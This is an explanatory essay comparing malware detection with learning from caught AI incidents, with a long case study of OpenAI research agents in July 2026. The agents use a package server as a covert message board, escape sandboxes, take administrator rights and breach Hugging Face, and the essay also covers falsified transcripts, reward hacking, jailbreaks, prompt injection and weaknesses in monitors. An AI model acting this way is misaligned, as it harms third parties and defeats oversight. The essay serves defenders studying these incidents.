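# Learning from one caught AI attack: what malware detection teaches

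## What is a caught AI attack, and why compare it with malware?

A caught AI attack is one detected instance of harm involving an AI system. Someone may have attacked the system, someone may have used it to attack others, or the system may itself have done damage that nobody asked for. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. A developer can connect such a model to a web browser, a command line or an email account so that it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. After an attack is caught, the defenders (usually the company that built the model, sometimes a firm that uses it or an outside evaluator) often have only that one record to learn from, and the next attack will probably look different.

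Analysts of malware, software that damages computers or steals from their owners, have been in this position for decades. They get hold of one malicious program, take it apart, and try to build something that will recognise the next one. Their method suits the AI case fairly well, though not everywhere, and AI developers have one big advantage over malware analysts.

### Three kinds of caught case

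In the first kind, a person jailbreaks a model by finding an input that gets it to give help it was trained to refuse. The best-known early example is "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that users asked chatbots to play so that the chatbots would drop their restrictions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares this to privilege escalation, the stage of an ordinary break-in where an intruder gains powers that the system meant to withhold. The model already has the ability to help, and only its training to refuse stands in the way. Attacks often combine jailbreaking with prompt injection, but the paper treats the two separately. In prompt injection, an attacker gets instructions into the text that a model reads, for instance by planting them in a web page or a calendar invitation.

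In the second kind, a person uses a model to attack someone else. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude to run phishing and malware operations against Ukrainian and other European government bodies.

In the third kind, a model acts against its instructions or well outside its task, and no human directs the attack. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes an example from a cybersecurity exercise that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a larger case from July 2026, in which models under test broke into another company's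 systems. The phrase "against its instructions" applies only loosely to Mythos 5. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access but did not list which systems were in scope, so Mythos 5 crossed no written boundary. Anthropic still judged its conduct reckless, because the model had ample evidence that it was on the real internet.

One incident can belong to two kinds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that deceived Claude about its purpose by posing as staff of legitimate security firms. The group then used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful of them. The distinction is still useful because it affects what a defender can do. Anthropic could ban that group's accounts, but after the PyPI upload it had no hostile account to ban and could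 only investigate its own model.

### How a malware laboratory handles a new sample

In malware work, a sample is one captured malicious program. By extension, the record of one caught AI attack is also a sample. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a 2013 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much of the procedure for handling a sample.

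Handlers usually catch malware after an antivirus alert or odd network traffic. No such sign is fully reliable, so they check whether they actually have malware. If they can't tell, the handbook advises them to respond as though they do, since the damage may grow while they wait for proof. They then look for a match in antivirus vendors' databases. A new threat may take hours or days to appear there, and a customised one may never appear. If they find no match, they have to analyse the malware themselves.

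The analyst first isolates the sample on a test system with no route to working machines. This is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The analyst can infect the simulated computer, watch it from the real one, and then replace it with a fresh copy.

Static analysis means reading the program without running it, so the malware can't spread during the analysis. The analyst pulls out any readable text, such as web addresses, and uses a disassembler to turn the machine code into instructions that a person can follow. The analyst can also find abilities that the program would use only under rare conditions. Static analysis takes skill and time, and malware authors scramble their code to make it take longer.

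Dynamic analysis means running the program in the sealed machine and recording what it does, including which files it changes, which processes it starts and which addresses it contacts. This is sometimes much quicker than looking for traces afterwards. But a run shows only what the program did that time, and NIST notes that some malware can detect a virtual machine and change its behaviour. In practice, analysts alternate between running the program and reading its code. When they see something odd in a run, they read the relevant routine, and they use the code to explain what the run left unclear. They also examine the infected computer with their own trusted tools, because the malware may have tampered with the security software already on it.

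The findings go into a detector, which is any written rule or trained classifier that separates attacks from harmless items. YARA is a common tool for written rules. A YARA rule consists of a set of patterns, which may be text or raw bytes, and a logical condition that combines them. The example in YARA's documentation lists three patterns and reports any file that contains at least one of them as "silent_banker".

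Once an analyst has a rule, they look for related attacks. A variant is an attack that differs in form from the caught case but uses the same idea or serves the same purpose, and a family is a group of samples that share an origin, code or method. *YARA and YARA-X*, a Portland State University course page, describes the use of YARA at every stage of malware analysis. VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, uses YARA in two search services. Livehunt checks new uploads against an analyst's rules, and Retrohunt checks older ones. Within a single organisation, an analyst can do the equivalent by searching mail, web and network logs for other machines with the same symptoms.

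The last step is for organisations to share information with each other. Peers may have already seen the threat, and NIST recommends building relations with them in advance. NIST is more cautious about public mailing lists, where first-hand accounts are often incomplete or wrong.

AI developers have begun to follow a similar order. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps for handling misuse of its models: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. Malware analysts would recognize the first two and the last two. The middle two are closer to police work, since attribution means identifying who was behind the activity and disruption means banning their accounts. The list has no isolation step. In a misuse case, the evidence is activity on the company's own service, and the company can cut off access.

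### One example fits many rules

Suppose that a captured program arrived by email and contains all three patterns in YARA's example. A rule that requires any one of the patterns will catch it. So will a rule that requires all three, a rule that matches only this exact file, and a rule that blocks every program arriving by email. A single caught case can only test whether a rule flags that case, and all of these rules do. They differ in how they treat other items, and one example gives almost no information about those.

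A detector can make two kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags as an attack, and a missed attack, or false negative, is a real one that it lets through. A rule that blocks only the exact attack that was caught produces hardly any false positives but misses every variant. A rule that blocks everything of that kind catches variants but also blocks a lot of legitimate activity. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand will raise a thousand false alarms for every million harmless requests. Measuring missed attacks requires other attacks besides the one caught, and measuring false positives requires a large amount of ordinary traffic.

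The Chinese espionage case shows how much the possible responses to an attack can vary in breadth. The narrowest was to ban the accounts. A somewhat broader rule would flag the attackers' cover story that they were security testers, but real testers truthfully say the same. A still broader rule would be to refuse to scan any system for weaknesses, which would shut out people who scan their own systems to repair them. A defender could also ignore the wording and monitor the request rate, since the campaign sent thousands of requests at rates of several per second. Each of these rules would have caught the campaign at some point. A detector that judged each request separately would have had less evidence, because the attackers had split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, and began prototyping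 early detection for autonomous attacks.

Malware analysts can ease the problem by grouping samples into families. If a new sample resembles forty older ones, the features all forty share are a reasonable guess at what the next one will have. AI defenders mostly lack attacks sorted this way. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, observes that four years after prompt injection came to light, analysts still record most attacks as verbatim text. An exploit developer will name the working parts of a classic software attack, but will describe a prompt injection by reciting its text. Two analysts cannot even agree on whether a DAN prompt and white-on-white text hidden in a résumé are the same kind of thing.

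### What the two fields have in common

Attackers can easily change the form of an attack without changing its purpose, whether by repackaging malware or by rephrasing a request to a language model. McHugh points out that a model can turn many different wordings into the same action, and proposes that analysts label an attack by what the attacker wants (which tool, which effect) rather than by its wording. Malware analysts reached a similar position when they supplemented fixed-pattern matching with behavioural detection, which recognises an attack by what it does.

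Attackers in both fields also react to being detected. Espionage groups traditionally used a custom toolkit until defenders wrote signatures for it, then spent time and money building another. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had AI agents watch for detections and rebuild the malware whenever a security product flagged it, which makes each replacement far cheaper.

Attacks on language-model applications have also grown more like malware in structure. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that many of the attacks went through four or more stages of a seven-stage sequence, which includes steps long typical of malware, such as persistence and spreading to other systems. They call these attacks "promptware". Their comparison is partly an effort to promote the new term, but the stages they describe come from documented attacks on production systems. McHugh cites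 a malware sample, found in circulation, that combined both kinds of attack by including text meant to persuade an AI analyst to declare it harmless.

Observing malware or an AI model can change how it behaves, which makes the evidence less reliable. Some malware does nothing harmful when it runs in a virtual machine. A language model may likewise act differently when it concludes that it is being tested. Anthropic encountered a version of this problem when it rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation. Newer models took harmful actions there only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far those results apply to the real world.

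### Where the comparison breaks down

A malware sample is a fixed file, so two laboratories can study identical copies. When it behaves differently in two runs, they can usually trace the difference to something in the code or the machine. A language model typically picks each word partly at random, so it can behave differently from the same starting point. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model broke into third-party systems, realized that they were real, and stopped. When the investigators re-ran the model from points within the transcript, it went on attacking in most of the re-runs, so the recorded ending was less reassuring than it looked.

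A transcript is one sample of a model's possible behaviour. It proves that the model can behave that way, but it is little evidence of how often it does. A few harmless repeats don't show that the model is safe, either. Anthropic measured harm in roughly 30% of runs for two newer models in a replica of one exercise. At that rate, if runs are independent, five in a row will all be harmless about one time in six (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.17).

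The sample is also harder to define. A malware sample is mostly a file, while an AI incident depends on the model version, the instructions, the documents the model retrieved and the state of every tool it touched. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, calls for at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. It warns that even these may not allow an exact replay if the model interacted with live outside services. The record can also be unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

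Malware analysts seldom need to ask whether harm was intended, because the program's author intended it. When a model deletes the code that monitors it, the cause may be deliberate defiance or a confused attempt to speed something up, and the essay argues that the two call for different remedies. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should stop a confused model, but a model set on subversion would find a way around it.

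Malware and prompt injection also differ in how fully the flaws they exploit can be fixed. When malware gets in through a flaw in a program, the vendor can often fix that flaw permanently. McHugh reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against expecting the same for prompt injection, because current language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, and some of the risk may never go away.

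A malware analyst has the program but almost never its author. AI defenders have an advantage in the third kind of case, because the attacker is the model and its developer has it. The developer can return the model to any moment in the incident, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and found that the model stopped its attack only when the evidence of a real network was unambiguous. The developer can also contain the model, as OpenAI (2026) did when it deactivated, encrypted and restricted the research model behind the July incident. None of this helps with the person behind a jailbreak or an espionage campaign, who is as hard to reach as a malware author.

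Having the model also doesn't let investigators do the equivalent of static analysis. A disassembler turns malware into instructions that a trained person can read, but nothing comparable exists for the billions of numbers that make up a language model. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, the results only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state. Investigators therefore rely heavily on re-running the model. This is dynamic analysis, and it has always had the weakness that a program may behave differently when it is observed.

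Many investigators do not have access to the model itself. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can test whether poisoned training data caused this. The financial firm has logs, prompts and retrieved documents, and can replay the parts of the system it controls. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, and has to infer the cause by probing the system or building a stand-in for it. The provider may also update the model without notice. The regulator therefore has less to work with than a malware analyst, who has the malware file.

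## What happened when OpenAI fixed one caught case in July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI had the model, the logs and the servers where the trouble began. Its security team found one case on July 5, fixed what it had found, and let the tests resume on July 7. By July 8 agents were on the internet and exchanging messages again. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

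### From the first sighting to the first fix

The agents ran code in sandboxes, virtual computers sealed off from outside systems. OpenAI gave many of them no internet access and meant to keep agents on separate tasks apart. But all the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traced the trouble to that server. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking others for a file that its task lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

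At about that time, an internal team noticed both an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped a run as a result.

On June 27 a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using them for another week.

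OpenAI responded only after the agents became so active that they brought the server down late on July 4. Less active agents might have continued for much longer. On July 5, responders investigating the outage found a user account and other changes that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and concluded that an intruder had administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

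### What the first fixes addressed

The responders' changes over those two days all concerned the server, and each did roughly what they wanted it to do.

| Fix on July 5 and 6 | What it addressed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the paths by which agents had become administrators, and reporting the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer | The particular route | Agents failed to regain administrator rights until July 13, when they found a different flaw |
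| Restricting the requests that agents could send to the server | The particular route | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but agents got out on July 8 through another weakness |
| Removing the credential that the agents shared | The shared resource | Agents managed to use the rebuilt server without it |
| Rebuilding the server | The shared resource | The old message board disappeared, and agents started a new one on July 8 |

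The first two fixes worked like a malware signature that matches one file. They stopped the attack that OpenAI had caught, but agents found another way to the internet only about 47 hours after the new server came online. The new message board was also a variant of the old one.

None of the fixes addressed the agents' behaviour, and the conditions that encouraged it remained when evaluations resumed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find the board and join in. Every sandbox could also still reach the package server.

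The internal research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face had also learned from the earlier episode. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the old board and the old route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found training tasks in which agents had earned rewards after breaking into parts of their environment they were not supposed to access. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' notes, which OpenAI describes as a side effect, but it did not change the model.

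OpenAI had to close those flaws, but it was a mistake to restart the evaluations after doing only that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the events of the next few days. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

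### Why the July 5 responders did not know about the board

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant. A different team had made the observation in late May, so a gap between teams explains part of this, but not all of it. Incident responders had identified the board themselves on June 27, eight days before the July 5 response, and somehow that finding did not reach its leaders.

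The way OpenAI classified the problem probably contributed. The evidence on July 5 was a server under an intruder's control, a familiar security problem with a familiar fix. Messages between agents look less alarming, and OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood even the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developer did not want) to solve hard tasks. According to the technical report, such behaviour may fit neither the safety nor the security category, and recognising it can take several specialist teams.

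The reforms that OpenAI announced in August include rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, a list of the teams that must respond, and a clear decision about who can stop a run, which suggests that these were missing before. Outsiders still can't tell why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals, some of which "should have triggered an earlier response".

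A malware laboratory would have compared the July 5 case with its older samples. OpenAI had two earlier records of the same activity, and either would have given the responders reason to ask why agents kept seeking each other out.

### The second response

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

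The key alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a security tool flagged odd account activity inside OpenAI. The activity came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and that response, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own breach, and that match helped connect the two investigations.

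This time OpenAI's fixes went well beyond the particular route. It blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access for research sandboxes, and eventually removed the package server from that environment. By July 23 it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it.

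Even this broad response had gaps. On July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same model family. Some of the July 19 activity had come from a separate internal model, which recovered key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to gain administrator access. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It was running without its public safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure its full ability. In a later test, OpenAI found that restoring the production instructions and tooling could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

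OpenAI then searched its records, as other AI companies have done after their own incidents, and reviewed millions of transcripts from training and evaluation. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. So the case that responders caught on July 5 was a late example of behaviour that had been increasing for a while.

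OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the controls it added in response would slow research. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Its monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts). Since August, OpenAI has required these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

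The pause rule may be the most important of these changes because staff now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas the one on June 27 continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. NIST gives malware handlers similar advice about suspected infections. The rule still depends on somebody answering the page, and in August OpenAI was still building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered.

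In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In October, it described stronger containment, which it had attacked with its own best models before resuming frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the models' findings into escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating across isolated tasks. These resemble what went wrong in July, but this time OpenAI was looking for them deliberately. In August, it had also promised a tool for halting evaluations across the company. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a product called Control Room, dated November 9, as a new way to "track and stop AI workloads".

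### Would the new monitors have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI says that if the extended monitoring it had deployed by late August had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

Part of this is easy to believe. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors before the incident, but they did not run on these evaluations. This was also an especially easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning, because the agents reasoned quite openly about what they were doing. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack on Hugging Face, and went ahead. METR found that many agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but not in disguising their reasoning.

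The number of agents made detection easier still. Within hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined. A monitor that catches only one such agent in ten would miss all 50 about one time in 200 if its misses were independent (0.9 to the fiftieth power is roughly 0.005). In practice its misses would cluster, because the agents were writing about the same things, so the chance of missing all 50 would be higher. Even so, a fairly weak monitor could pass this test and still be likely to miss a single agent working alone.

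The bigger problem is that OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied in detail. For its review of past runs, it had tuned the monitors to improve their recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches, on the kinds of behaviour seen in July. OpenAI has not made clear how much of that tuning went into the deployed system. If most of it did, the test resembles checking a YARA rule against the file that an analyst used to write it, where a match is weak evidence that the rule will catch the next attack.

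OpenAI also gave no false positive rate with the claim, which matters more under a 30-minute rule. METR reports that the experiments begun on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one agent in a thousand, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, which would take ten hours to clear at half an hour each. Good behaviour is also hard to distinguish from bad here. OpenAI notes that most cheating in training involves things like finding answers on public websites, and that it often wants its agents to look for shortcuts.

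An early alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the people who received it correctly identified the message board, but they had no rule or habit that would have made them stop the run. With more than a day's warning, responders working as fast as those on July 19 would have had plenty of time to intervene, if they took the warning seriously. The claim therefore depends on the pause rule as much as on the monitors.

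The choice of deadline also makes the system look slightly better. OpenAI counts back from the breach of Hugging Face, and its timeline lists the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. But agents had broken into a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal about 44 hours earlier, on the morning of July 9. An alarm "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could have come before or after the Modal intrusion.

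The outside investigators could say a good deal about why agents joined the attack, but almost nothing about why staff missed the warnings or whether the new monitors work. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from July 7 to July 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

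Even within that remit, the three investigators had to work quickly. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that the investigators faced well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis, and had no access to the research model behind 95% of the agents. Fuller data arrived late and greatly changed their view of what the agents were trying to do. Jackson and Ford object most to OpenAI choosing the investigators and deciding what they saw. In the company's favour, METR took no payment and states that OpenAI's unmarked redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

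A second outside team, Rein and Kaufman (2026), found new weaknesses in the monitoring itself, which they report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. But they tested the system as it stood on July 21, before the changes that OpenAI's claim depends on.

Better evidence would come from attacks that the monitors' designers had not already studied. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes a newer system with four automated layers ahead of the human responders. The lowest layer is a set of probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Above it are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI evaluates this system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat it. The recorded incidents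 have the same weakness as the August test. The simulated attacks and red-teaming can provide better evidence, as long as the people who design them do not also tune the monitors.

Outside evaluators may eventually do some of this. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) sets out claims about monitors that evaluators working inside a developer could test one at a time. One is that monitors cover every internal use of a model, which was false at OpenAI in July. Another is that monitors would detect a rogue agent if there were one. OpenAI's August claim supports the second, but only for one attack, by many agents that made little effort to hide their reasoning.

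## What should a defender extract from a single example?

Most of OpenAI's fixes on July 5 and 6 blocked one specific route, and agents soon found others. The responders could have drawn broader rules from the same evidence. Malware analysts have five main kinds of rule, which fail in different ways. Roughly from narrowest to broadest, they are an exact hash, a text or byte pattern, a similarity hash, a behavioural rule and a vulnerability signature.

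In an invented example, someone in an office has written a small program that prints a picture of a goose on the shared printer 30 times an hour, with the caption "Honk if you hate Mondays". The program works from any computer because the printer accepts jobs from people who have not logged in. The office technician finds one copy of the program and wants to stop the goose pictures.

### Five rules from one program

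The technician could start by blocking the file's hash, a short string computed from the whole file. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so this rule should not flag harmless files. But changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), an essay by the security analyst David Bianco, rates hashes as the most accurate kind of indicator, but says that in many cases they may not be worth tracking.

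A signature is a little harder to escape. The technician could write a YARA rule that catches any version of the program still containing the caption. A new caption would defeat the rule, and the same caption in capitals would too, because YARA is case-sensitive unless the rule's author turns this off. *YARA-X Rule Authoring*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, advises authors to ignore case only when they have evidence that it varies between samples. With one sample, the technician has seen nothing vary and has to guess how loose the pattern should be.

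A text pattern also flags harmless items that contain the same text, such as the technician's own email warning staff about the caption. Very common patterns flag many more. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million published YARA rules, most of them copies, and tested the widely shared ones on malware and 2,000 harmless files. One rule, which looked for a common way of encoding data as text, produced 1,337 false positives. An automated checker had given the shared rules an average score above 99 out of 100 for writing quality, so a well-written rule may still be useless. One of the better rules looked for specific machine code and restricted where in the file it could appear, and it produced no false positives.

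A similarity hash changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. The common tool ssdeep cuts a file into pieces, hashes each piece, and scores the similarity of two files from 0 to 100. The technician might block anything that scores above 70 against the goose program. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker has to alter large parts of a file before the score drops much. But *BCD* (2021), a study of such tools, warns that a few well-placed changes can give a nearly identical file a completely different ssdeep result. Both can be true, because ssdeep handles ordinary edits well but does badly against an attacker who has studied it.

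When someone builds a malicious program from a harmless one, similarity hashes tend to flag the harmless one too. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a remote-login server with a hidden back door, which closely resembles the ordinary server. If the prankster started from the office's label-printing tool, the technician's rule may also block the labels. A stricter threshold would let the labels through but miss more geese. Similarity hashes are still useful for finding candidates that a person then checks, and VirusTotal uses several of them (*Half-Moon Cookie*, 2026).

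For a behavioural rule, the technician runs the program on an isolated computer and records what it does. The rule might flag any program that sends the same page to the printer more than 20 times in an hour. It doesn't depend on the file's contents, but it will miss a prankster who prints more slowly. It will also flag a colleague who prints 50 party invitations one at a time. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, pointed out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that a virus uses the same system services as ordinary programs, so someone has to define which uses are legitimate.

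A vulnerability signature covers every input that could exploit a given weakness. Here it would flag any print job sent without a logged-in user. The prankster can defeat it only by finding another weakness, for instance by borrowing a colleague's password. But the rule will also stop an old stockroom program that has always printed without logging in.

The table compares the five rules after three ordinary changes to the program, each made separately.

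| Rule | New caption | Program rewritten in another programming language | Five geese an hour instead of 30 | Harmless item it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Misses | Misses | Misses | Almost nothing |
| Text pattern (the caption) | Misses | Catches | Catches | The warning email |
| Similarity hash | Catches | Misses | Catches | The label-printing tool |
| Behavioural rule | Catches | Catches | Misses | The party invitations |
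| Vulnerability signature | Catches | Catches | Catches | The stockroom program |

A rule's breadth alone does not determine whether it survives changes to the attack. The caption rule is crude, but it still works after a rewrite that defeats the similarity hash. If the technician flagged anything that matched the caption, the similarity hash or the behavioural rule, he would catch the attack after any one of these changes, but he would also flag the email, the labels and the invitations. A prankster who made all three changes at once would get past everything except the vulnerability signature. At that point the technician should probably make the printer require a login instead of writing more rules.

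### Writing a rule for the weakness

Software companies often need time to repair a flaw, and a vulnerability signature can protect their customers in the meantime. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) showed how to produce such a signature automatically from a single attack.

Their definition has two parts, a program P and a condition c that describes an unsafe event, such as writing outside the memory that the program has set aside. Running P on an input x leaves a record of every step, T(P, x). The inputs that exploit the weakness are then

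L(P, c) = { x : T(P, x) satisfies c }.

A perfect vulnerability signature flags every input that triggers the vulnerability and no others. The captured attack is only one of those inputs. Defenders use it mainly to locate the vulnerability, then concentrate on analyzing the program.

The method replays the attack to find the instruction where the unsafe event happens. It then works out which conditions an input must meet to reach that instruction and trigger the event, and turns those conditions into a rule. Brumley and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that copies a web address into a space that holds only four characters, and a sample attack with a five-character address. The resulting rule matches any address of five or more characters after the right opening letter, whatever those characters are.

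For real programs, the exact set of inputs that exploit a flaw is hard to describe in a way that a filter can check quickly. A fully accurate signature may have to run part of the original program, including its loops, so the check might never finish. Regular expressions, the text patterns that most filters use, are fast but cannot count or compare values freely. Brumley and colleagues chose to tolerate missed attacks rather than false positives.

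A signature for a flaw in a small web server took little more than a second to produce. Another, for the widely used name server BIND, raised no false positives on 1,000,000 real requests. If those requests were independent, zero false positives is consistent with a true rate of up to about three per million.

Even a rule about the weakness can include accidental features of the caught case. Brumley and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their signatures catch every variant of an attack from a single example. In these two tests, they analysed only the path that the sample attack took through the program. By their own account, attackers could reach the web server's flaw with either of two kinds of request, but the signature covers only the kind in the sample. Caballero, Liang and colleagues, one of whom was on the 2006 team, later wrote that such methods had limited coverage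 and that small variations often got past the signatures.

### What a rule costs the attacker

Bianco's pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders block them. File hashes are at the bottom because attackers can change them with almost no effort. Network addresses come next and are nearly as easy to replace, followed by domain names, which attackers have to register and which may take a day or two to work everywhere. The middle of the pyramid contains the traces an attack leaves in network traffic or on a computer, such as an odd spelling in the name a tool gives to websites. If defenders block one of these traces, the attacker has to work out what they noticed.

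The attacker's tools are near the top. *The Pyramid of Pain* puts similarity hashes at this level, along with YARA rules that still match a file after moderate changes. An attacker who loses a tool must find or write another and learn to use it. The attacker's methods are at the top. A group that can no longer use its usual methods has to learn new ones or give up.

Bianco was reacting to how defenders had used the security firm Mandiant's February 2013 report on a Chinese hacking group. Its appendices described traces of more than 40 of the group's tools, but most of the discussion he saw was about a list of domain names. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* offers a likely reason, which is that indicators higher on the pyramid are also harder for defenders to collect and apply. The rules that are easiest to deploy therefore tend to be the easiest for attackers to escape.

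The ranking is based on Bianco's experience. In 2013, he assumed that replacing a tool would take attackers research, development and training. The Russian group in Anthropic's report left that work to AI agents, so some attackers can now replace a tool with much less effort. The July incident gives a rough measure of how long fixes delay attackers that are AI agents. OpenAI's fixes kept them off the internet for about two days and away from administrator rights for about a week.

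The pyramid also has no level for the defender's own weakness. Fixing that weakness can make many attacks useless at once, no matter who has them, so defenders have good reason to look for it before perfecting a rule about the attacker.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Suppose a perfect detector, D, could correctly classify any program as a virus or not. Cohen imagines a program that contains D and uses it to check itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing. If D classifies it as not a virus, the program infects another file. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

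Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, also concludes that a perfect virus detector is impossible, but uses a different argument. He attaches a virus to the end of a harmless program, so the virus spreads only if the harmless part finishes. A perfect virus detector could then determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

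This means any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program, but the proof sets no minimum on how often. Evans points out that a detector could be right nearly all the time. It could even avoid one kind of error entirely by flagging everything or flagging nothing. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but even the cheapest has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes, instead of a perfect answer, a risk assessment that a program can compute for a large class of behaviours.

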